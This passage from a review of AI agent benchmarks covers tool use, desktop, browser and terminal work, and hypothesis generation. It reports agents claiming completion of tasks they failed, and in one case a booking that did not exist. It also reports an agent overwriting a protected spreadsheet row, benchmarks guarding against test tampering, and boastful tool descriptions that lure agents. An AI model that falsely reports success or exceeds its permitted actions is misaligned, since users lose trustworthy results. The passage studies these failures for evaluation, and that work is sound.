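Another possibility is that the labelling changed. GLM-5.1, from a third developer, has almost the same profile as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with 3.8% early stopping and 22.5% faulty synthesis. All three also have unusually few wrong-tool failures and unusually many malformed calls. It would be a little surprising if models from three developers had independently come to fail in such similar ways, and the same pattern would appear if the labelling model had treated this batch differently. Having people check a sample of the labels would help settle this.

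A researcher can see when an agent has stopped early because the answer is incomplete. But if the agent retrieves the right measurements and averages the wrong column, the answer looks complete and cites genuine sources, so a biologist would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

### Tests that scripts check

The judge in *MCP-Atlas* reads what the agent wrote, whereas other benchmarks use scripts to check what the agent did. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) introduced one of these, Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. An agent might have to monitor a company's database for anomalies and write a report that follows the company's operating manual. The applications start with realistic contents, such as an online course with dozens of students, and every task has its own script to check the result.

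Tasks in *The Tool Decathlon* take about 20 turns on average. The best model in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of them, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard lists GPT-5.4 at 54.6% in March 2026, using the default agent. The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so the standard error is up to about five percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

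The length of the tasks may account for much of the difficulty. If an agent had to get 20 turns right in a row, with the same chance of success on each, a task success rate of 38.6% would imply about 95% per turn, and 54.6% would imply about 97%. This is a rough guide because real agents can recover from some mistakes, but it suggests that small improvements in per-turn reliability can produce large gains on long tasks.

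*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of script to score agents on 231 tasks covering maps, code repositories, finance, 3D design, browsing and web search. Format checks test whether the agent followed the required layout. Static checks compare its output with facts that don't change, such as a past share price. Dynamic checks fetch the answer at the time of scoring, which allows questions about tomorrow's weather or the price of a future flight. An agent must pass every check to complete a task.

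GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, completing 43.7% of tasks. It passed 60.2% of the checks in an average task, so it partly completed many of the tasks it failed. Scores are low partly because Luo and colleagues replaced any task that a model could consistently solve within five tries. The 43.7% therefore can't be read as GPT-5's success rate on typical requests. Newer models may well do much better.

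Unlike a judge who reads only the answer, a script can detect when an agent reports work it hasn't done, like the flight-booking agent whose reservation didn't exist. A script can also confirm that the agent didn't change other records. Dynamic checks still work when the data changes, unlike a fixed list of claims.

Claim scoring works better than scripts when the answer is an explanation, because a judge can accept different wordings and the claim scores show which part of the answer was missing. Scripts can be strict about things users don't care about. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 36% of MCP-Universe's format checks, and a correct answer in the wrong layout still counts as a failed task. This is appropriate if another program has to read the output, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the agent found the right information.

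*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Scripts check whether each call names a real tool, is structured correctly and runs without error, and a model judge scores the planning and the final answer. Some of its 104 tasks resemble the groundwork for a hypothesis. In one, the user wants to know why melanoma patients with the BRAF V600E mutation so often become resistant to treatment. The agent has to collect the mutation's frequency, the five most influential recent papers, trials that are recruiting patients, the known mechanisms of resistance and reports of side effects, all with real identifiers.

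The models' scores on the scripted checks barely differ. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, named a real tool in 96.1% of its calls, against 100% for GPT-5. The judge's scores differ much more. On respecting the dependencies between steps, Llama got 0.22 out of 1 and GPT-5 got 0.65. This agrees with the *MCP-Atlas* finding that well-formed calls are no longer the main obstacle. GPT-5's overall score of 0.749 averages the judge's ratings with its near-perfect script results, so it isn't a success rate and doesn't conflict with the 43.7% in MCP-Universe. The judge's ratings deserve some caution because the same model, o4-mini, both generated the tasks and judged the results.

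### Why agents choose the wrong tool

To find out why agents choose the wrong tool, rather than only label the error, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted altered copies of real tools among the originals. Each copy has one specific flaw, so the choice of copy indicates what the agent overlooked. They ran eight models on 120 tasks, three times each, with flawed copies of the tools that each task might call for. Six models were commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and two were small open ones. The percentages below are the share of tasks containing a given flawed copy in which the agent called that copy at least once.

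| Trap | Flaw in the planted tool | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of power that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Covers only a special case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old data, as its description admits | 2.1% | 14.4% |
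| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires an input that the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The commercial models mostly avoided tools whose descriptions or inputs revealed a practical problem, but they were misled by tools with boastful descriptions. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose `advanced_convert_units`, which claimed "research-grade" accuracy, over `convert_units`. It chose the boastfully described tool in 57.9% of the tasks that included one. When Anand and Chattaraj toned down the wording, the rate fell to 49.2%, so the boastful wording itself accounted for part of the preference.

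People could disagree about whether this is a mistake. Using a tool that returns old data to answer a question about today's exchange rate is plainly wrong, but someone choosing between two unit converters might reasonably prefer the one that claims to be more accurate. However, that claim came from whoever wrote the description, and the agent had no evidence for it. A server's author could exploit this preference to attract calls to a worse tool.

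On average, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to planted tools, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. More expensive models weren't always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.1%, did about as well as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.9%. Agents that called a planted tool and then switched to a correct one completed 52% of tasks, compared with 16% for those that didn't switch. Switching may not explain the whole difference, since stronger models are better both at recovering and at the rest of the task.

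These results come from a small set of templated tasks with invented data. Anand and Chattaraj tested only two models from each commercial developer, so a different selection could change the six-model averages considerably. The study is better evidence about which flaws lead models to choose the wrong tool than about how often agents do so in practice.

Models can also do worse when more tools are available. Luo and colleagues repeated some MCP-Universe tasks with unrelated servers connected, for a total of 94 tools. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks fell from 22.2% (ten tasks) to 11.1% (five), and GPT-4.1's rate on browser tasks fell from 23.1% (nine tasks) to 15.4% (six). Because these counts are small, the size of the effect is uncertain.

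Real collections of tools can be far larger than those in any of these tests. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial catalogue of about 8,200 tools, whose descriptions are together too long for any model tested to read at once. The researchers' company, Arcade, sells a system in which the agent describes what it needs and receives a short list of matching tools. In trials with 100 tools, the agent's first search returned everything the task required in 304 of 327 sessions. The first search missed 24 required calls, only one of them because the system ranked the tools badly. Most of the others were missed because the agent, when dividing up the task, didn't realize it would need a tool and so never asked for it.

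## Tests of working in a browser, a desktop and a terminal

Every tool in the tests above was a named function with declared arguments, which fixed in advance what the agent could do. Much scientific software has only windows and menus, so an agent has to look at a picture of the screen and choose where to click and what to type. In a browser it chooses which links to follow, and at a command line it can run any command the system accepts. An agent can therefore do the same job in very different ways. For example, it might correct a spreadsheet column by clicking through the cells or by writing a script that edits the file directly.

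### OSWorld and its longer successor

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the desktop benchmark OSWorld in April 2024 and announced a revised version in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). A typical task is to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome, and a script checks the state of the computer afterwards. Steel.dev, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, reports that the best early model scored 12.24% and people scored 72.36%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the revised version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

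The median task takes a person about two minutes, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models do longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6% of these longer tasks.

In one task, the user asks for help submitting an expense claim. The agent has to read the rules on account codes, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, get the employee's details from an old claim, and fill in an awkward web form. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the user. The researchers host their own copies of the websites, so every run starts from the same state.

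The agent works from screenshots and can take up to 500 steps. Claude models act through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, and the others write short pieces of code that move the mouse and press keys. With both methods, the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, and agents click where its close button used to be. They miss even though they understood the page correctly, which can't happen when an agent calls a function by name.

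Models also differ in how much they use the visible interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to applications, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. On a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure but missed one of the approvals. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. OSWorld 2.0 mostly scores the final state, so a shortcut that produces the right result usually counts. That is reasonable if the user only wants the claim submitted, but it makes the score weaker evidence that an agent could run a microscope whose control program can only be operated through its visible interface.

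### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which are conditions that the final state should meet. Programs check most of them. A model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments contribute 11.53% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests another agent on the benchmark, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a perfect score and partial accuracy as the average score over all 108 tasks.

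In a hypothetical task, a biologist asks an agent to copy heat measurements for eight yeast strains from a folder of PDFs into a spreadsheet, plot them, and upload the files to the lab's website. Partway through, a colleague writes in the team chat that strain 6 was contaminated and should be left out, but the agent never looks at the chat.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet has the requested name | 0.10 | 0.10 |
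| Measurements for the seven sound strains are correct | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strain 6 is left out | 0.15 | 0 |
| Chart has labeled axes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Files are in the right folder | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.85** |

The run earns 85% partial credit but doesn't count as complete. If the agent made one such mistake in each of ten tasks, its partial score would be 85% and its completion rate zero. An agent that finished five tasks perfectly and made no progress on the other five would score 50% on both measures. The biologist might well prefer the second agent, because its failures would be obvious. The first would give her a tidy chart that includes a contaminated strain, and she might base a hypothesis on that strain.

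Partial credit helps developers distinguish an agent that nearly finished a task from one that never started, but ranking models by it can give a different order than ranking them by completed tasks. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, of which completed tasks account for 20.6 points, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete.

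Completion also falls sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. As in Toolathlon's long tasks, small errors add up, and Yuan and colleagues found that less than 7% of each model's effort went to recovering from errors and repairing them.

### Which OSWorld 2.0 scores can be compared

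OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score includes partial credit, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8% rather than its 20.6%. The comparison is still loose because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

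OpenAI also estimated the time per task by simulating delays, and got about 40 minutes for Astra and 75 for Sol. The human median is 1.6 hours, but this doesn't mean that Astra works more than twice as fast as a person, because the human figure covers the full set of tasks and assumes finished work, whereas Astra leaves some tasks unfinished.

Completion rates have risen too. In late November 2026, the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* listed Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% of tasks completed and 77.67% partial credit. Another row for the same model at the same effort setting lists 31.43% and 68.31%. The rows may come from different releases, since Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading. The model's two completion rates differ by 13 points, which is more than the gap between most neighboring models, so a small difference in rank is weak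 evidence that one model is better than another.

Google DeepMind reports scores of 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 80.9% for Astra on the offline part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. These scores probably include partial credit, since they far exceed the completion rates. If so, partial-credit scores are getting close to their maximum, while full-completion rates can still separate the best models.

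### BrowseComp

OpenAI published scores for the same models on three other benchmarks, and the gap between its own two models varies widely by benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% | – |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
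| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 52.6% | 55.8% |

OpenAI created BrowseComp to test whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 problems, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page on the AI news site gentic.news. To give an invented example, an agent might have to find a paper on yeast, published between 2008 and 2012, that thanks a rowing club in its acknowledgments. Finding the paper could take days, although checking a proposed one takes a minute. The score depends on the final answer, not on the pages the agent visited.

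BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The 1.1-point difference between Astra and Sol could therefore be due to chance. The benchmark is close to saturated for these models, and answers published online could inflate their scores.

Checking whether a hypothesis is novel takes the same kind of searching as BrowseComp, but every BrowseComp question has an answer to find. Someone checking for novelty has to decide when to stop searching and conclude that no earlier paper exists. A high BrowseComp score is little evidence that a model can make that decision well.

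### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office work that runs across several applications, such as customer records, email and spreadsheets. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells automation software. The agent never sees a screen. It can search descriptions of about 500 kinds of request that 47 simulated applications accept, and send any request it composes. Zapier scores models on more than 600 private tasks.

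Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in detail. A salesperson writes that the company has closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal, and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The records contain three deals with nearly identical names. Two spreadsheets hold outdated rows beside current ones, so the agent has to pick the newer exchange rate (€120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000) and the newer customer category. An old email contains the rule about whom to notify, which adds a second team if the customer has an urgent support case. That case is filed under the customer's parent company.

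A program then checks six conditions. The right deal must be marked as won, and two teams must have received emails with the correct details. Three other teams must have received no notice, which stops an agent from passing by emailing everyone. The agent must meet all six conditions, since the official score gives no partial credit.

When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of tasks. Scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them easy. Finding the right tools was only a small part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of tasks in the standard test and 14.3% when given only the tools each task needed. Even small models passed around 80% to 100% when given hints about which requests to make and what to put in them. This suggests the hard part was working out which records and rules mattered.

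The models also declared success on most of the tasks they failed: 72% for Opus, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini. In one common mistake, the agent processed only part of a list of emails or sales leads and then reported the task as done. The same mistake would badly mislead a researcher who asked an agent to screen 200 papers for evidence against a hypothesis.

AutomationBench still separates models well. Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Sol, and Google DeepMind lists Gemini 4 Carbon higher than both, at 53.9%. On Zapier's leaderboard in early December, the top scores by business area ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

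Agents score much higher on the same kind of work under a different scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives credit for each objective that an agent achieves without violating a guardrail, a rule about what it must not do. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 79.3%, and it achieves 94% of objectives if violations are ignored. Some small, older models commit no violations, most likely because they do very little.

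### Terminal-Bench

At a command line, an agent can install software, write programs and run them, so almost any computing job is possible. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a Terminal-Bench task: a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. The agent might have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, a 3D design or a trained model. A related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science, tests agents on research workflows.

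Terminal-Bench's tests check what the agent produced. Since version 3.0, they have run in an environment separate from the agent's, which the maintainers say prevents many ways of tampering with the result. This separation also lets them correct a faulty test and regrade old attempts without rerunning the agents.

A Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. Claude Fable 5 solved 83.8% of tasks in version 2.1, 33.8% in version 3.0 and 44.5% in version 4.0. Version 3.0 introduced harder tasks because the older ones no longer distinguished the leading models from one another. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

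For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave agents eight hours per task, corrected 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. They removed two tasks as saturated, which they define as every model in the latest generation solving the task in all five attempts, and two more because solutions had become public. They plan to keep revising the tasks, so the benchmark may stay useful for longer than a fixed set would.

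In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* with 64.8%. Astra scored 58.2%, close to the 57.9% that OpenAI reported for it. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, which covers variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. The lowest of the 23 models scored 11.2%, so the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

The order at the top is less certain. Google DeepMind quotes runs by Artificial Analysis in which Opus 5.5 scored 59.6% and Astra 59.1%, a lead of half a point compared with 6.6 points on Snorkel AI's board. On that board, Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, and Astra in OpenAI's, Codex. A difference in agent software could explain the smaller lead.

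OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score of 58.2% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, but a full run cost about $600 with Sol and $3,300 with Astra.

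## Hypothesis tests with a known answer

Terminal-Bench can score an agent's work because its tasks come with tests that check whether the result is correct. No such test exists for a new scientific hypothesis, so evaluators use questions with known answers. They hide a published finding from the model, plant a rule in a dataset for it to discover, or compare its hypotheses with results published later.

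### Hiding a published finding

MOOSE-Chem, a 2025 system for proposing hypotheses in chemistry and materials science, set the pattern for this kind of test. Its developers assumed that most hypotheses combine a research background with one or more "inspirations", pieces of knowledge that nobody had connected with the question before. For example, backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, applied the chain rule from calculus to the problem of adjusting a multi-layer network.

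*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) is a benchmark built on this assumption from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, including cell biology, physics, law and mathematics. A language model split each paper into a research question, a summary of earlier methods, the inspirations (usually two or three papers that it cites) and the hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked the results for 62 papers and found no major error in 92% and no error at all in 82%. FIRE-Bench applies the rediscovery idea to machine learning findings.

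The first of three steps is to find the inspirations. The model is given the question and the titles and abstracts of 75 papers. A few are the true inspirations, and the rest come in equal parts from closely related work, the same discipline and unrelated disciplines. The model narrows the 75 to 15 and then to three. The goal in one question was a cheap, eco-friendly material that removes the dye methylene blue from water. GPT-4o correctly chose a paper on making silver nanowires, because its method of controlling particle shape might help. It also chose a paper on biochar composites, which looks far more relevant but was not a true inspiration.

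All 12 models in the test date from 2024, so the scores are for an older generation of models. GPT-4o did best, and much better than chance, with 45.7% of the true inspirations among its final three papers. Picking at random from only the true inspirations and the closely related papers would find about 11%. This is a fairer baseline than the 4% expected from picking among all the papers, because the models had little trouble rejecting those from unrelated disciplines.

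In the second step, the model composes a hypothesis. It receives the true inspirations, whatever it chose before, drafts several ways of combining them with the background, and merges the best parts. A model judge then compares the result with the hidden hypothesis, which usually has at most three key points:

| Score | What the proposed hypothesis covers |
|---|---|
| 5 | All key points, with nothing unhelpful added |
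| 4 | All key points, plus unhelpful additions |
| 3 | Two key points, but not all |
| 2 | One key point, but not all |
| 1 | At least one key point, but used differently |
| 0 | No key point |

One question was how to deliver dacarbazine, a cancer drug, to breast cancer cells with less harm to the rest of the body. In the hidden paper, researchers combined the drug with carbon quantum dots, which are tiny carbon particles, and coated them with exosomes, small membrane-wrapped packets released by cells, in this case breast cancer cells. GPT-4o also proposed attaching the drug to carbon dots, but it enclosed them in an acid-sensitive gel that imitates glucose, to target cancer cells that take up a lot of sugar. The proposal scored 2 out of 5 because it matched the carbon dots but missed the exosomes. According to the judge's explanation, the gel could help, but the scale gives no credit for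 that.

Alibaba's Qwen Plus had the highest average for this step, at 57.5% of the maximum. That is about 2.9 points, slightly less than the score for matching two key points.

In the third step, the model chooses between a paper's hidden hypothesis and each of 15 rivals. A model wrote the rivals from wrong or incomplete inspirations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the hidden hypothesis 81.6% of the time and GPT-4o 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many models mostly favored whichever hypothesis came first. GPT-4o chose correctly in both orders for only 27.0% of pairs, compared with 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has tested the rivals, so a correct choice shows only agreement with the published paper.

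### Whether the three steps add up to discovery

Liu and colleagues call the three steps sufficient, meaning that a model that did each of them perfectly would also make the discovery perfectly. They take this argument from MOOSE-Chem and write the first two steps as

P(*h* | *b*) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(*i*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *I*) · P(*h*ⱼ | *b*, *h*ⱼ₋₁, *i*ⱼ)

Here *b* is the background, *I* is the whole literature, *i*ⱼ is the *j*th inspiration and *h*ⱼ is the hypothesis after using *j* inspirations. The chance of reaching the final hypothesis is the product of the chances of finding each inspiration and of combining it correctly with the hypothesis so far. This procedure produces many candidate hypotheses, so the model also has to rank them.

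The logic works if hypotheses come from a background plus inspirations in the literature. The benchmark is weak evidence that they do, because the extraction software was built to find this pattern. It kept searching each paper until another model call judged the set of inspirations sufficient. The students' check is better evidence, but the students came from only four of the 12 disciplines.

Hypotheses that start from an unexpected observation fit the equation less well. Alexander Fleming's idea that a mold could kill bacteria came from a contaminated culture dish. The equation still holds if the dish counts as part of the background, but then the model would not have to notice something odd, which was part of the discovery. The model is also given the research question.

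A bigger problem is that the sufficiency claim depends on perfect ranking, which would require a model to know which hypothesis is true. For most scientific questions, finding that out takes an experiment. The claim is right in a sense, but only because perfect ranking already includes the hardest part of discovery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can revise a hypothesis after seeing experimental results.

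The steps are also easier in the test than in research. The model searches 75 papers that are certain to include the answer, and the next step supplies the right papers even if the search fails. If a hypothesis needed two inspirations, and a model found each independently 46% of the time, it would find both only 21% of the time. The results support the conclusion that 2024 models could often pick out a useful paper from a shortlist and reconstruct part of a published idea. This is narrower than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models can discover hypotheses on their own from a research background.

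### Whether the model remembers the finding

Liu and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onward to guard against contamination. GPT-4o's training data end before then, in October 2023, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have later cut-offs (June and July 2024). The developers of the Qwen and DeepSeek models didn't state a cut-off.

To check for memorized findings, Liu and colleagues scored the models again on papers published after July 2024. Scores for the first two steps changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The share of pairs ranked correctly in both orders changed more, but it rose for nine of the 11 models, including from 27.0% to 35.0% for GPT-4o. If the models had relied on memory, it should have fallen, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, from 76.4% to 72.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between samples, but since most models improved, it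 seems more likely that the newer pairs were a little easier. Either way, there is little sign that memory inflated the original scores.

This check doesn't work for newer models. GPT-5's training data run to September 2024, so it may have seen many of these papers. Liu and colleagues reply that their extraction is automatic, so anyone can rebuild the benchmark from more recent papers. That would work, but scores from different years would then come from different papers, and it would be hard to tell whether a higher score reflected a better model or an easier set of papers.

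A model's training data can also include a finding whose journal article appeared after the model's cut-off date, because researchers often post a preprint or present their results months before the article is published.

### Planting a rule in the data

A model can't rely on memory if the testers made up the answer. For example, testers could generate records for 1,000 imaginary yeast strains, in which a strain survives heat only if GENX is active and a second gene is silent. The model is given the records and has to state the rule. Testers can make the task harder by adding conditions, irrelevant measurements or random errors.

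*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with six methods of generating hypotheses, using 194 datasets that cover seven real tasks and five synthetic ones with planted hypotheses. The methods found valid patterns, but recovery dropped sharply as the synthetic tasks got harder. On the harder ones, the best combination of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the planted hypotheses. The work first appeared in April 2025, so current models may well do better.

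Some rules are hard because the obvious reading of the data is wrong. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces *OpenHypBench*, which starts from public tables and generates data from seven kinds of known causal mechanisms. In one kind, called Simpson's paradox, a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. For example, a treatment might appear to harm patients overall while helping both mild and severe cases, because doctors mostly give it to the severe ones. A model could name the right treatment and outcome but get the direction of the effect wrong, and a test that checked only the variables would miss the error.

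Testers who know the whole mechanism can also use it to check whether a hypothesis nobody planted is true, which they can't do with a hidden paper. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) points out that earlier tests on empirical data generally lack a fully specified mechanism, so a pattern that looks right may be a coincidence or have another cause.

A planted rule can provide clean evidence that a model can find a pattern in data. But someone else chose what to measure, and the rule belongs to a family the testers thought of in advance, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can think of a new kind of mechanism or decide which data to collect.

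Testers can also take the answers from a knowledge base, a structured record of established relations such as which genes a drug affects. The benchmark TruthHypo does this for biomedical hypotheses, to measure how often plausible ones lack support. An unsupported hypothesis isn't necessarily false. If a model proposes that a drug activates GENX and the knowledge base has no such entry, the claim may be true but unstudied. A knowledge base is therefore better for catching invented evidence than for recognizing new ideas.

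### Releasing the evidence in stages

A single score doesn't show how much help a model needed. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) tested four offline models on materials science articles published in March 2026, after the models' training cut-offs. The models predicted each article's main result in one sentence at three stages. They first saw only a topic and a research question, then also the null hypothesis (the claim that the treatment makes no difference), and finally also the experimental procedure.

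One study compared two treatments for plant fibers used to reinforce plastic. Fibers treated with a natural potash salt produced a composite with better mechanical properties and heat stability than fibers treated with sodium hydroxide, the conventional method. Given only the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that sodium hydroxide would improve strength more, and scored 0. GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would be about as good or modestly better, up to an optimum level of treatment that the study hadn't reported, and scored 0.5. Given the full procedure, GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8.

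To compute these scores, GPT-5 splits the prediction and the true result into separate claims. It gives a pair of claims 1 if they agree on the direction of an effect, −1 if they conflict and 0 if they concern different effects. If TP is the sum of the positive scores, FP is the total size of the negative ones, and RE is the number of true claims plus any extra predictions that agree with them, then

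precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / RE
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models aren't penalized for predictions about things the study didn't measure, which score 0 and don't change these totals. The scoring is also lenient about the size of an effect. GPT-5.4 got its perfect score for predicting that potash would be "comparable to or slightly better than" sodium hydroxide, although the study found it significantly better.

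| Model | Question only | With null hypothesis | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Giving models the null hypothesis raised their average F1 by 0.11 to 0.19, while giving them the procedure, which describes what the researchers did, changed it by less than 0.02. The null hypothesis states both the treatment and the outcome, and published studies usually report an effect, so a model can do well just by contradicting it. Lew and colleagues report no baseline for that strategy, so it is hard to tell how much of the later scores reflects scientific reasoning. The question-only scores are more informative, though they still measure the ability to predict a result more than the ability to think of a question worth asking.

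The choice of articles is another weakness. Lew and colleagues report using 45, but their list has 40. Some are reviews, which have no experimental result to predict, and a hospital study of patients on mechanical ventilation is listed under "mechanical materials". GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which Lew and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. All the models predate the GPT-6 generation. Their averages vary enough between articles that small gaps between models mean little.

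### When a different hypothesis is just as good

GPT-4o's proposed gel for delivering dacarbazine scored 2 out of 5, though it might work as well as the published method, or better. Any test with one hidden answer can give a low score to a good idea that differs from that answer. This matters most for original ideas, which researchers most want from a model. Partial credit for key points helps only when the new idea overlaps with the published one.

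*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) responds by no longer treating the published hypothesis as the correct answer. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases, with 625 from papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and 363 from company finances, computer failures and accident investigations. GPT-5.4 rewrote the material in each case to resemble what was known before anyone reached a conclusion, and an auditing agent checked that the rewrite didn't reveal the conclusion. The published hypothesis then competed anonymously against hypotheses from 15 models.

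A model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compares two entries at a time, in both orders. It considers whether they fit the facts, go beyond restating them and come with good evidence or a plan for a test. A statistical model turns these verdicts into ratings. In its standard form, entries A and B have strengths π_A and π_B, and

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + θ√(π_A π_B))

where a larger θ means more ties. Every entry starts at a rating of 1,500.

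Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 1,654, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,653 and GPT-5.4 with 1,631. The hypothesis from the source document came fourth with 1,591. It did best in accident investigation, where it came second, and worst in social science, where eight models beat it. The models tested date from early 2026 or earlier, and several have since been replaced.

This comparison doesn't show that three models are better than scientists at forming hypotheses. GPT-5.4 extracted the scientists' hypothesis and often reworded it, so the judge wasn't comparing the scientists' own writing with the models'. The judge also had no information about which hypothesis turned out to be right. A scientist may have chosen a less striking hypothesis because it was more likely to be true or easier to test.

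The ranking also depends on how the judge is asked to rate the hypotheses. In a larger comparison by Zhong and colleagues, all 15 models entered twice, once answering directly and once working through a series of analytic techniques. The source hypothesis came eighth of 31 entries in pairwise comparisons, but first when the same judge scored each entry separately from 1 to 5. They prefer the pairwise ranking because nearly all the separate scores were above 4, which barely distinguished the entries. That is a reasonable argument for using the pairwise ranking to compare models, but it doesn't settle whether the models' hypotheses are better than the published ones, because the two methods disagree on that.

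Human experts partly supported the judge's rankings. On 1,500 comparisons, their overall ranking of the entries agreed closely with the judge's, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The judge was least reliable in biomedicine, one of the fields where hypotheses are most expensive to test. There τ was 0.53, which means that the experts and the judge put about a quarter of pairs in opposite orders.

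HypoArena doesn't penalize a good alternative hypothesis, but it lacks the main advantage of a known answer, a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how promising an idea looks.

### Checking hypotheses against later papers

Another way to test hypotheses is to compare them with later research. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads papers on a topic two months at a time, updates its notes and proposes about three hypotheses per period. They ran it on 50 machine learning topics using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. A smaller model filtered out weak matches between the hypotheses and later papers, and GPT-4o rated the remaining matches out of 10. A hypothesis counted as a hit if it had a match rated 6 or more.

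In November 2024, for example, the system proposed combining three existing techniques to make training from human feedback more stable. A paper with a similar combination appeared 15 months later. On average, hits came 404 days before the matching paper.

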